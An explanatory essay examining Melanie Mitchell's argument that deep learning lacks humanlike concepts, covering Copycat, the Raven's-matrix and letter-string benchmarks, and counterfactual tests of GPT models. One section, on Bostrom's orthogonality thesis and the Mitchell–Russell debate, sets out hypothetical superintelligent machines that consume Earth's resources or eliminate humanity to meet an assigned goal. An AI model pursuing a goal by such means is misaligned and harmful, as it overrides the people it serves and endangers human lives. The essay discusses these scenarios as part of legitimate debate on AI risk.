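# Melanie Mitchell's objection that deep learning lacks humanlike concepts

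## What does Mitchell think a concept is?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on analogy and abstraction in machines since the 1980s, thinks human concepts are mental models that people can run in their imagination and extend by analogy to new situations. She thinks deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence, does not produce such concepts. Her objection draws on the work of Douglas Hofstadter. She read his book about minds and machines, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), sought him out and wrote her doctoral dissertation under him, as she recalls in the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1* (2021).

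A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Whatever such a network has learned about bridges is stored in its weights, since nobody writes a definition of "bridge" into it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions.

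Mitchell's favourite example of a concept is the bridge. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) grants that a computer vision system can label a photograph of the Golden Gate "a bridge", but people also understand ant bridges, the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and a bridge across the gender gap, mostly without noticing that the word no longer refers to a structure over a river. They can make bridges too, such as by stretching a leg from the couch to the coffee table. And they can answer odd questions, such as what happens to a car whose driver tries to cross a drawbridge while it is up, or which two sides the gender-gap bridge connects.

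To answer the first question, a person needs a mental model, which is an internal representation of how something works that can be run to predict what will happen. The person imagines the road tilting up and ending while the car keeps moving. To answer the second, which involves no road or car, a person has to work out what plays the part of the two banks. That takes analogy, which is perceiving that two situations are alike in essence though they differ on the surface. Mitchell uses "abstraction" to mean extending a concept to new situations, including ones far removed from anything a person could see or touch, and she thinks analogy drives it.

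### Two strands

In the 2021 review, Mitchell writes that some cognitive scientists have proposed that every concept, even the most abstract, corresponds to a mental model rooted in perception. On their view, people simulate these models to generate predictions and counterfactuals. Others, she writes, have argued that analogy underlies how people form and adapt concepts.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou belongs to the first group. Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, cites him for evidence that people understand even abstract concepts by mentally simulating physical actions. She also cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who studied the metaphors in ordinary speech. People describe social life in terms of temperature, for example, when they say that someone greeted them warmly or gave them the cold shoulder. Mitchell says that this view, which ties thinking to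 the body, remains controversial. She takes from it an account of what mental models are for. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, says they let people predict the results of possible actions, plan in unfamiliar situations and imagine what would have happened if they hadn't stopped the car in time. She says this is possible because the models reflect the causes of events and not merely the correlations among them.

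Hofstadter represents the other strand, and Mitchell quotes his definition, "a concept is a package of analogies". *Surfaces and Essences*, by Hofstadter and Sander, argues that a long succession of analogies, made unconsciously over many years, creates each concept and continues to enrich it. On this account, a child forms the concept of a bridge by analogy from the start, likening the second bridge to the first, and later extends it to a bridge loan by the same process.

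Neither idea entails the other. A flight simulator contains a model of an aircraft that anyone can run, but it will never extend that model to a falling share price. A program could also match up the descriptions of two situations without having a model of either. So requiring both abilities is a stricter test than requiring either alone, and evidence that a machine has one is not by itself evidence that it has the other.

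Mitchell does want both, and she connects them most openly in interviews. She told VentureBeat that she particularly likes Barsalou's definition of a concept, "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". For example, people can imagine real trees, cartoon trees, family trees and a company's tree-shaped chart. She described a concept as a "generative mental model" tied into a huge network of other concepts. Analogy draws on this network. Someone who knows about trees can recognise the branching in a picture of a human lung and apply what they know, without classifying the lung as a tree.

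In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell*, Mitchell gives an example of how analogy and mental models work together. She sometimes sees a person riding a bicycle and holding the leash of a dog running alongside. She recognises this as walking the dog, although nobody is walking, because she connects riding a bicycle with going on foot. This analogy lets her apply her mental model of walking a dog and infer that the rider is probably out for exercise and not on the way to work.

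Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, puts the same ideas in order. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Mitchell starts from the "core knowledge" that people develop from infancy about how objects move, how living things differ from inanimate ones and what other people believe and want. This knowledge gives rise to mental models that let someone simulate, say, a dog pulling on its leash. She then brings in Barsalou's claim that people also run such simulations for stories and texts, and Lakoff and Johnson's claim that bodily metaphors structure abstract thought. Metaphor naturally connects these ideas, since treating time as money is itself an analogy from something familiar to something one can't see. Mitchell describes how the ideas might fit together but doesn't offer a worked-out mechanism for the whole, though she and Hofstadter did build one for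 one part.

### Copycat

Copycat is a computer program that makes analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the program has to change ijk in the same way. Almost everyone who is given this problem answers ijl. Some people suggest ijd, because the last letter of abc became a d, but even they find it less compelling. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell meant the letters to stand for things in general. The relation between a letter and its successor is an idealised version of "parent of" or "neighbour of", and a run like abc is an idealised family or neighbourhood.

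The program has four interacting parts. Its long-term memory is a network of roughly 60 concepts, including *letter*, *group*, *successor*, *predecessor*, *leftmost* and *opposite*. The length of the link between two concepts represents how far apart they are in meaning, and it changes during a run. A workspace serves as short-term memory and holds the strings and whatever structure the program has found in them so far. Perceptual agents, which are small pieces of code, build that structure and sometimes tear it down. The fourth part, the temperature, is a number that measures how well the current structures fit together and controls how randomly the agents act, with higher temperatures making them act more randomly.

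In one of Mitchell's own problems, abc changes to abd, and the program has to change ppqqrrss in the same way. A run might go as follows. The workspace starts with bare letters and a high temperature. One agent finds that b is the successor of a. This activates the concept *successor* in the network, which sends out more agents to look for successors elsewhere, until the workspace represents abc as a chain. Comparing abc with abd yields the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". Other agents find identical neighbours in ppqqrrss and bind them into pairs. This activates *group*, and the pairs turn out to form a successor chain of their own, with pp in the place of a and ss in the place of c.

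Applying the rule literally would give ppqqrrst, which breaks up the last pair. But *letter* and *group* are close together in the network, and the pairs have made *group* highly relevant, so the program can substitute *group* for *letter*. The rule becomes "replace the rightmost group by its successor", and the answer is ppqqrrtt. Hofstadter calls this substitution a conceptual slippage. As the program builds the correspondences, the temperature drops and its choices become less random.

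The rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" fails for xyz, because z has no successor and Copycat's alphabet does not wrap round to a. Replacing the last letter by d instead gives xyd, which is about as unsatisfying as ijd was. A better answer uses the fact that abc begins the alphabet and xyz ends it. If a corresponds to z, the two strings are mirror images, and several concepts slip together: *first* into *last*, *rightmost* into *leftmost*, and *successor* into *predecessor*. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which changes xyz to wyz. Although two terms of the original rule have turned into their opposites, many people will feel that changing xyz to wyz is doing the same thing as changing abc to abd.

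Slippage needs a reason, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call pressure. In xyz the pressure arises because z has no successor. In ijk there is no such pressure, and they call it "downright bizarre" to read that string backwards and answer hjk. Much of the program's design is meant to keep far-fetched ideas possible but rare. In *The Right Concept at the Right Time* (1990), Mitchell and Hofstadter ran Copycat some 650 times on a harder problem: if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to? Its most frequent answer was mrrkkk, with an average final temperature of 42. Less often it answered mrrjjjj, which depends on counting the letters in each group (one, two, three) and raising the last count to four. Those runs ended at an average of 14, by far the lowest of any answer. A lower temperature means that the program's structures fit together better, so its most coherent answer was not its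 most frequent one. When Mitchell compared Copycat with human volunteers, she found that it matched them "to some extent".

### The dispute over structure mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner had proposed that an analogy is a mapping between two structures, and that people prefer to map whole systems of connected relations over isolated resemblances. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a rival to Copycat, implemented this theory. It takes two situations already written out as logical statements, for instance that planets revolve around the sun and that electrons revolve around the nucleus. It pairs statements whose relations match, combines the pairs into consistent sets and ranks those sets, scoring deeply connected systems highest.

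Mitchell thinks Gentner is right about what makes an analogy appealing, but she objects that somebody has already done the hard part before SME starts, which is deciding what counts as an object or a relation. For example, Joe Biden once described himself as a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. If a programmer has recorded the Golden Gate as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two, SME's rules will not pair them. People have no such trouble because they make these decisions while they are comparing the two.

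Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, had pressed this point much further. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition "even in principle", so one can't defend a program like SME by supposing that another module will one day supply its representations. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that this confuses interaction with inseparability. The lungs and the heart depend on each other completely, yet physiologists learn a great deal by studying breathing and circulation as two systems. Their counterexample was Phineas, a program that contains SME. Phineas starts with a description of a hot brick cooling in water and no theory of heat. It retrieves a case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, maps that case onto the brick, and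 proposes a new process that works like a flow of heat. Where the mapping leaves gaps, such as what the heat flows through, Phineas searches its background knowledge and maps again. It thus alternates between building representations and mapping them, using a separate module for each.

Forbus and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument on the question of principle. They could cite Mitchell's own 1993 book on Copycat, which cleanly separates the parts that build representations from the parts that compare them. Her 2021 position, that programs should interleave the two processes as she believes people do, is more modest than the one Chalmers, French and Hofstadter took. Phineas does interleave them. Mitchell can still answer that SME relies almost entirely on other modules for its representations, and that the words in them mean nothing to the program. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer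 Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she said "revolves around" was "just a symbol" for SME, which had no internal model of what it meant.

Forbus and his co-authors had their own complaints about Copycat, and Mitchell now concedes the main ones. She and Hofstadter wrote its concept network by hand, and the program can adapt the concepts it has but cannot learn new ones. It also never has to recall a relevant situation from memory, since the user supplies both halves of every comparison. Mitchell calls its design and tuning "somewhat ad hoc". *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes a 2021 workshop where someone asked her whether a program could learn such a network. She suggested that methods which search for small programs to represent concepts might help, but said they were still limited and needed a great deal of search.

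Copycat also leaves out the other half of her theory, because it can't run a situation forward to find out what would happen next. It can find a successor, produce one, or swap the concept *successor* for *predecessor*, but nothing in its world has weight, moves or wants anything. It models how someone might extend the concept of a bridge from the Golden Gate to the gender gap, but not how they might predict what happens to a car on a raised drawbridge.

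## Why did Mitchell conclude that deep learning lacks such concepts?

Copycat could stretch the concepts its programmers had written, but it could not learn new ones. A deep network can learn its own representations from raw pixels, without a programmer deciding what counts as an object or a relation. In her 2021 review, Mitchell counts this as an advantage over both Copycat and SME. She objects to what the networks learn, and she makes that argument across two papers from that year.

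1. People can deal with new situations because they have concepts that they can simulate and extend by analogy.
2. Deep networks learn statistical associations in their training data. These are often shortcuts, meaning regularities that give right answers without the ability that a test's designers wanted to measure.
3. So the networks lack concepts of the human kind, and they make errors when a situation differs from their training data.
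4. So success on a narrow task does not show that researchers are on a path to general intelligence.

Mitchell doesn't set the argument out in this form, and her own wording is more careful. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) writes that deep learning systems "often" cannot learn abstract concepts. She calls it "a matter of debate" whether more layers and more training data would produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental is missing. Her claim that networks lack humanlike concepts is therefore about the networks of 2021. In the review, she describes one kind of deep learning as potentially more promising: meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. Citing these papers for the view that deep learning can never produce concepts overstates her claim.

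### Raven's matrices

Her main evidence comes from Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test John Raven created in the 1930s. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with one square blank. The figures change along the rows and columns in a pattern, and the test-taker chooses which of eight candidates fits the blank. A program built around SME had solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard test, but people had divided the pictures into objects for it, and programmers had supplied its vocabulary of shapes and changes. A deep network has to learn all of that, and 60 problems are far too few to learn it from.

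Researchers therefore wrote software to generate problems in bulk. Mitchell reports that Barrett and colleagues produced a set called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million problems for training and 200,000 for testing. Their software picked between one and four combinations of a relation, a type of object and an attribute, then drew a grid to match. The best of their networks chose the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Mitchell calls this impressive, but the network reached that accuracy only when the training and test problems could contain any of the same combinations. Accuracy was notably lower when the test required a network to extrapolate to combinations or values outside its training set.

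Zhang and colleagues suspected that the PGM problems were so similar that a network could fit the quirks of the software that generated them without reasoning. In 2019 they built a smaller but more varied set called RAVEN, with 70,000 problems, and trained several networks on 42,000 of them. The network that had scored 63% on PGM scored 15% on RAVEN, barely above chance. The best network scored 60%, and college students scored about 84%.

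The fall from 63% to 15% came when the problems were more varied and the network had about a thirtieth as many to learn from. The drop may therefore be due as much to the shortage of data as to any lack of reasoning.

Hu and colleagues then found a flaw in RAVEN. Its software made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, the wrong answers might include a large black triangle, a small black pentagon and a large grey pentagon. Most of the eight candidates are then large, most are black and most are pentagons, so choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer without the grid. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the eight candidates alone, and it scored about 90%, higher than the college students.

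That result proves that the shortcut existed, but networks given the whole problem might still have worked from the grid. Hu and colleagues then found better evidence that some networks had used the shortcut. They generated a new version of the set, choosing the wrong answers in a way meant to remove the clue, and some networks that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on it.

Researchers have since competed to raise the score on the repaired set. Mitchell replies that it may contain subtler biases, and that the networks are too opaque for anyone to tell what they rely on. That reply alone would let her discount any score, but she also describes a more informative kind of test. She says people should write the problems, keep them hidden and change them often, and systems should have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Testers should also vary each concept and add distractions to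 see whether the systems still succeed.

She told VentureBeat about another shortcut, in a network that she and her colleagues had examined. The network classified photographs by whether they contained an animal, and it had learned to detect blurry backgrounds. Animal photographers tend to focus on the animal, and the training pictures without animals had no blurry parts.

### Learning from a few examples

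Mitchell also objects to the amount of training the networks need, and this objection would hold even if RAVEN had no flaws. People do not train on thousands of matrices before they take Raven's test, and if they did, the test would no longer measure general intelligence. She thinks abstraction is fundamentally the ability to learn from a few examples. In her view, a network that needs 42,000 matrices before it can solve one has learned only to solve matrices, and she notes that the networks that did well could not transfer the skill to any other task.

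For contrast, Mitchell describes a program by Lake and colleagues that learned a handwritten character from a single example without using a deep network. Given one unfamiliar character, it could find another instance among 20 candidates at least as well as people. It could also draw new instances that human judges typically couldn't tell apart from a person's. The program represented each character as a short procedure for making pen strokes, which it could rerun with small variations.

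However, the program had first learned its stock of pen strokes from people's drawings of characters in 30 alphabets. People who take Raven's test have also had years of looking at shapes and counting things. Mitchell accepts this, and suggests that early childhood can count as the training for analogy. So she is asking for a learner that acquires general concepts first and then needs little or no practice on the particular task. A network could meet that demand after training on a vast amount of data, as long as the data were not thousands of examples of the task.

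LLMs made this more than a theoretical possibility. When Eevee (2021) posted *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that it seemed misguided to deny that GPT-3, an LLM released in 2020, was a step towards general intelligence. His reason was that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, the ability Mitchell had asked for.

### The four fallacies

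*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* is about why people keep expecting human-level AI too soon. Mitchell blames four fallacies. The most relevant to the argument about concepts is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell compares this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, an analogy she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who got it from his brother.

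Another fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Computers beat adults at chess long before they could match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving about. (Ngo agreed, but thought this also meant that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go had.) Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming a program after the ability its author hopes it has. Benchmark names have the same problem. A network can beat people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset without being good at answering questions in general.

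The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell traces it to the view, adopted by psychologists in the mid-twentieth century, that the mind takes in information, stores and processes it, and produces behaviour. On this view, the body matters only for input and output. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made a similar assumption when they proposed that something much like a digital computer has everything general intelligence requires. Deep learning researchers gave up hand-written symbols but, she says, kept the assumption. She compares their networks to a brain in a vat, which receives data and outputs instructions without acting on the world. She finds the same assumption in estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, as if the only other requirement were the right software.

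She contrasts this with embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body's systems for perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found that the brain areas that control thinking are richly linked to those that control sensing and movement, and that abstract thought uses neural maps based on the body. She also cites work by Barsalou, Lakoff and Johnson that informs her theory of concepts. If people understand a warm welcome partly through physical warmth, a system that has never felt anything must acquire the concept some other way.

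This evidence is about how people think, so it doesn't show that a machine would need a body to think. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell made a narrower claim. She argued that it's difficult to understand intelligence without considering the brain's body and surroundings, and that people who ignore them will wrongly expect machines to extract common sense from data without much interaction with the world. She did not suggest that anything beyond the brain produces intelligence.

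Critics disputed this fallacy more than the others. Ngo called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". If it means that concepts combine several senses, CLIP, a network that handles both images and text, is already a candidate. If it means that thought accompanies perception and action, programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world are candidates too. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* said that embodiment implied at most that engineers would need more computing power, perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times the estimate for a brain. That misses Mitchell's point, which is about where common sense comes from, not how much computation it takes.

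A commenter on that review makes a better case for embodiment than either the reviewer or Mitchell. A body lets a learner run experiments. A child can push a block, then leave it alone, and learn what the push did by comparing the two outcomes, whereas thousands of hours of video may never provide such a clean comparison. This would help explain how people form mental models that reflect causes and not just correlations. But the commenter adds that the body needn't be humanlike, and that a robot arm or an accurate simulation would do.

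Mitchell has since moved closer to her critics. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought that having one certainly makes learning more efficient. An agnostic can say that researchers have assumed without proof that a body is unnecessary, but it is odd for one to call that assumption a fallacy. She also said that human generality comes more from people's social embedding than from their individual intelligence. On this view, some of what machines lack lies outside any individual mind.

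### Superintelligence with arbitrary goals

In 2021 Mitchell still invoked the fourth fallacy to criticize two writers on the dangers of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bostrom had proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligent machine might care only about making paperclips and use up the Earth's resources to make them. Russell imagined a machine assigned to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels that decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero.

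Mitchell objects that these machines are supposed to be superintelligent, with the speed and precision of a computer, yet lack basic common sense. She says human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system that includes common sense, emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that it is "not at all clear" that anyone could separate them. She had gone further in an earlier newspaper article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), predicting that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives and other qualities by being embedded in human society, and that common sense and values would temper how it pursued those objectives. She acknowledged that she "can't prove" her belief that general intelligence cannot exist without humanlike limitations.

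The obvious reply is that the thesis is about possible minds in general, not human beings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks readers to picture the space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Evolution may have tied that skill to emotions and social instincts in people, but this is little evidence about whether the two must go together in a machine. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

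Mitchell's use of "common sense" also conflates knowing what people want with caring about it. Russell's climate machine would certainly need knowledge of people to get rid of them, but nothing in the story requires it to misunderstand them. Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by saying that such a machine may be well aware of the problems it causes, but that they are none of its concern. Ngo found it plausible that advanced AI systems would have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But sociopaths have all of these, he wrote, and nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence.

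In early 2021, Russell and Mitchell debated the motion that the pursuit of true AI is among the gravest threats to humanity's survival. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. The account interprets Russell as using "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future in the service of many different goals, and Mitchell as using it to mean something closer to helpful or benevolent. If so, she may be right about the word, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

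Her argument is stronger when it concerns which machines people are likely to build. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis is about logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. If engineers can reach general intelligence only by training machines on what people have written and done, the machines may acquire some human values too. A commenter on the review of her paper suggests that she should have argued this. It's an empirical claim about training, and the example of sociopaths shows that such training wouldn't guarantee human values.

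Mitchell also opposed the motion because she thought superintelligence was a long way off. In the 2019 article she had put general intelligence "many decades, if not centuries" away. Russell shared many of her doubts about the technology. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) wrote that deep learning systems often fail to generalise robustly and need far more data than people do, and he thought it too optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough. One could therefore accept her whole argument about concepts and still think that superintelligence would be dangerous.

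### Does the conclusion follow?

The networks in the Raven's studies learned from only one kind of puzzle, so they had no other experience to connect with "one more in each square". It's hardly surprising that such a network ends up with nothing like a human concept, and this is weak evidence about what a network would learn from much broader data. Mitchell could answer that training still rewards whatever produces right answers, however broad the data. But what produces right answers depends on the data. A majority vote was enough for RAVEN, while no single trick of that kind will predict the next word across a whole library. A huge collection of tricks might, though, so broader training doesn't by itself show that networks learn humanlike concepts.

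People take shortcuts too. Mitchell told VentureBeat that choosing among fixed answers is like taking a multiple-choice exam, where someone "might be able to perform well even without really understanding the answer". A student who spots the odd ones out may still have the concept, even though the exam didn't require it. To find out, the examiner must remove the clue. So a shortcut counts against a network mainly when the network fails without it, as some did on the repaired version of RAVEN. Failures after trivial changes count against a network for the same reason. A network that had learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level got worse when the paddle moved up or down by a few pixels, a change that would hardly affect a person who knew what a paddle was for.

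Her account of how people differ from networks also fits some networks better than others. According to VentureBeat, she contrasts the "generative" models that people form with the "discriminative" models of deep learning. A discriminative model sorts inputs into categories fixed in advance, such as dog, cat or coyote. This describes an image classifier or a network that picks one of eight answers to a matrix, but not an LLM, which composes its answers word by word and can be asked about both a bridge loan and the Golden Gate Bridge.

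Mitchell uses "generative model" to mean a model that lets a thinker apply what they know to a new situation, and fluent sentences don't prove that an LLM has one. She had much less evidence about LLMs, however. People understand "plus" as a function that they can apply to any two numbers, whereas GPT-3 got simple sums mostly right but sometimes made unhumanlike mistakes that depended on the question's phrasing. She took this as evidence that it used some other mechanism and had no robust concept of "plus". She also said she didn't think anyone really knew how to determine whether LLMs in general had such concepts.

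## Can large language models make abstractions and analogies?

In 2021, Mitchell wanted to see a system that could solve a new kind of problem with little or no practice. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 could do this. They gave it four kinds of analogy problems without training it on any of them, and compared its answers with people's.

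For one kind of problem, they turned Raven's matrices into text, with digits in place of shapes. An easy problem has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank. They had invented this format for the study, so such problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, although the best student got them all right. It also tended to do worse on the problems that students found harder, such as those that combined several rules. However, because the matrices were given as digits, GPT-3 did not have to divide a picture into objects. Mitchell had criticised SME because others had to do this step for it.

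Another kind of test used letter-string puzzles like Copycat's. Harder versions doubled the letters, reversed the string or used words instead of letters. In one, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" in the same way. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. It also matched or beat people on most tests of word analogies.

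Students clearly beat GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories had the same causal pattern as a third. GPT-3 did even worse on a problem that psychologists had once given to children, who had to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl using objects such as a cane and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 first read a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles. When asked, it could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem, but most of its solutions were elaborate contraptions that made no mechanical sense. Mitchell's account of concepts requires both drawing analogies and simulating situations with mental models. GPT-3 could draw the analogy, but it apparently lacked a good mental model of how tubes and gumballs behave.

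### Reordered alphabets

Webb and his co-authors had acknowledged that GPT-3's training data might have included letter-string puzzles from the web. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore rewrote the puzzles for a made-up alphabet. The rewritten puzzles are counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one assumption changed. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term, with examples such as doing arithmetic in base 9. A system with a general method should do about as well on the changed task as on the original, while a system that relies on examples from its training data should do worse.

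Hodel and West's alphabet has the usual 26 letters in a random order. It begins x y l k w b f z, and its fifteenth to nineteenth letters are h v g m u. Suppose kwbf changes to kwbz, and the solver has to change hvgm in the same way. The letters k, w, b and f are consecutive in this alphabet, though not in the ordinary one, and z comes straight after f, so the rule is the familiar "replace the last letter by its successor". The letters h, v, g and m are also consecutive, and u comes straight after m, so the answer is hvgu. A solver who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will change m to n and answer hvgn.

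Hodel and West also made the steps between letters larger, so the last letter in a puzzle like this one would move two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as they had on the originals. GPT-3 held up on the other two types, where it only had to delete a repeated letter or put the given letters in order.

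Mitchell and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol ran a cleaner test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024). They kept the one-place step but varied the alphabet, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made two alphabets out of symbols. Across all the puzzles, 136 people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were reordered and worse still with symbols.

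The models' mistakes were also less sensible. Some wrong answers followed another valid rule, such as changing ijkl to ijke because the last letter of abcd had become an e. These made up 39% of people's wrong answers, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then extended the test to other problems from the original study. When the blank in the digit matrices was moved from the bottom right corner to a random square, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols didn't change either's accuracy much. On the stories, GPT-4 chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the right answer came first but only 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

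The gap between people and models narrowed on harder letter-string puzzles. When a puzzle required three extensions of the rule at once, such as applying it to doubled letters in a reversed string with distractors, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%. These puzzles demand the most conceptual slippage, so people should have a large advantage on them if Mitchell's theory is right. Lewis and Mitchell's evidence is therefore mostly about simple analogies in strange settings. The published version, Lewis and Mitchell (2025), has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which names the only family of models they tested.

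### Analogy or counting?

Psychologists distinguish having an ability (competence) from showing it on a given test (performance). Someone can fail a test of an ability they have because the test also demands something else. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that this had happened to GPT-4. They thought a reordered alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

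They gave Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In the puzzle above, a program would turn kwbf into 4 5 6 7 and kwbz into 4 5 6 8. GPT-4 could then work out that the last number goes up by one, change 15 16 17 18 to 15 16 17 19, and look up the nineteenth letter, u. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% of the puzzles right, and the version that could run code got 22.5% when the researchers told it not to. With code, it did about as well as people, though nobody had told it to convert letters to numbers. Its errors also looked more human, since 38% followed another valid rule.

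Lewis and Mitchell replied that nobody needs to know that m is the eighteenth letter to see that u comes next. They added that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the letter-string world to exclude arithmetic, and that code helped less with sorting letters or repairing a broken sequence. They had also checked that the models could follow the new alphabets. When asked directly which letter came next, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time.

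Yet Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters were. So it could produce a successor on request but often could not recognise one. Solving the puzzle requires recognising that z is the successor of f. Webb and colleagues treat this as a side task that supplies the input to analogy, whereas Mitchell considers noticing the relation part of making the analogy, as it was in Copycat. The two sides mostly agree about what GPT-4 could do, and much of their dispute is about which steps count as analogy.

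The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could find a rule and apply it to a new case once it had the relations in a usable form. This is hard to explain as recall of puzzles from the web. But counting doesn't explain why moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy so much. A likelier reason is that when the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, and language models are trained to predict the next item. If so, the original matrices made the models look more capable than they were.

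These experiments mostly required the models to answer immediately, whereas people could take their time. Letting GPT-4 write out its thinking helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell left the testing of models trained to reason at length for later work.

Tests on other models have not resolved the disagreement. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the original findings on digit matrices with the open-weight model Mixtral. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children transferred analogies to unfamiliar domains but the LLMs tested did not. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models could usually replace a letter with the next one in the alphabet after seeing two worked examples, but had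 more trouble replacing it with the previous one. That test used the ordinary alphabet, so it provides little evidence about the dispute.

### ARC and ConceptARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, comes closer to the kind of test Mitchell had asked for. People wrote the puzzles, some of which stay hidden, and the solver has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

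Language models did poorly on ARC for years. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve 85% of a hidden set of puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54%. That December, Chollet and his colleagues tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on a different set of 100 puzzles. o3 is a reasoning model, an LLM trained further to write out long working before it answers. It scored 76% on a low effort setting and 88% on a high one, and Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

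Mitchell and her colleagues wanted to know how o3 had done it. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks she had helped create in 2023 around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people scored 91% on these tasks and GPT-4 scored 25%. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

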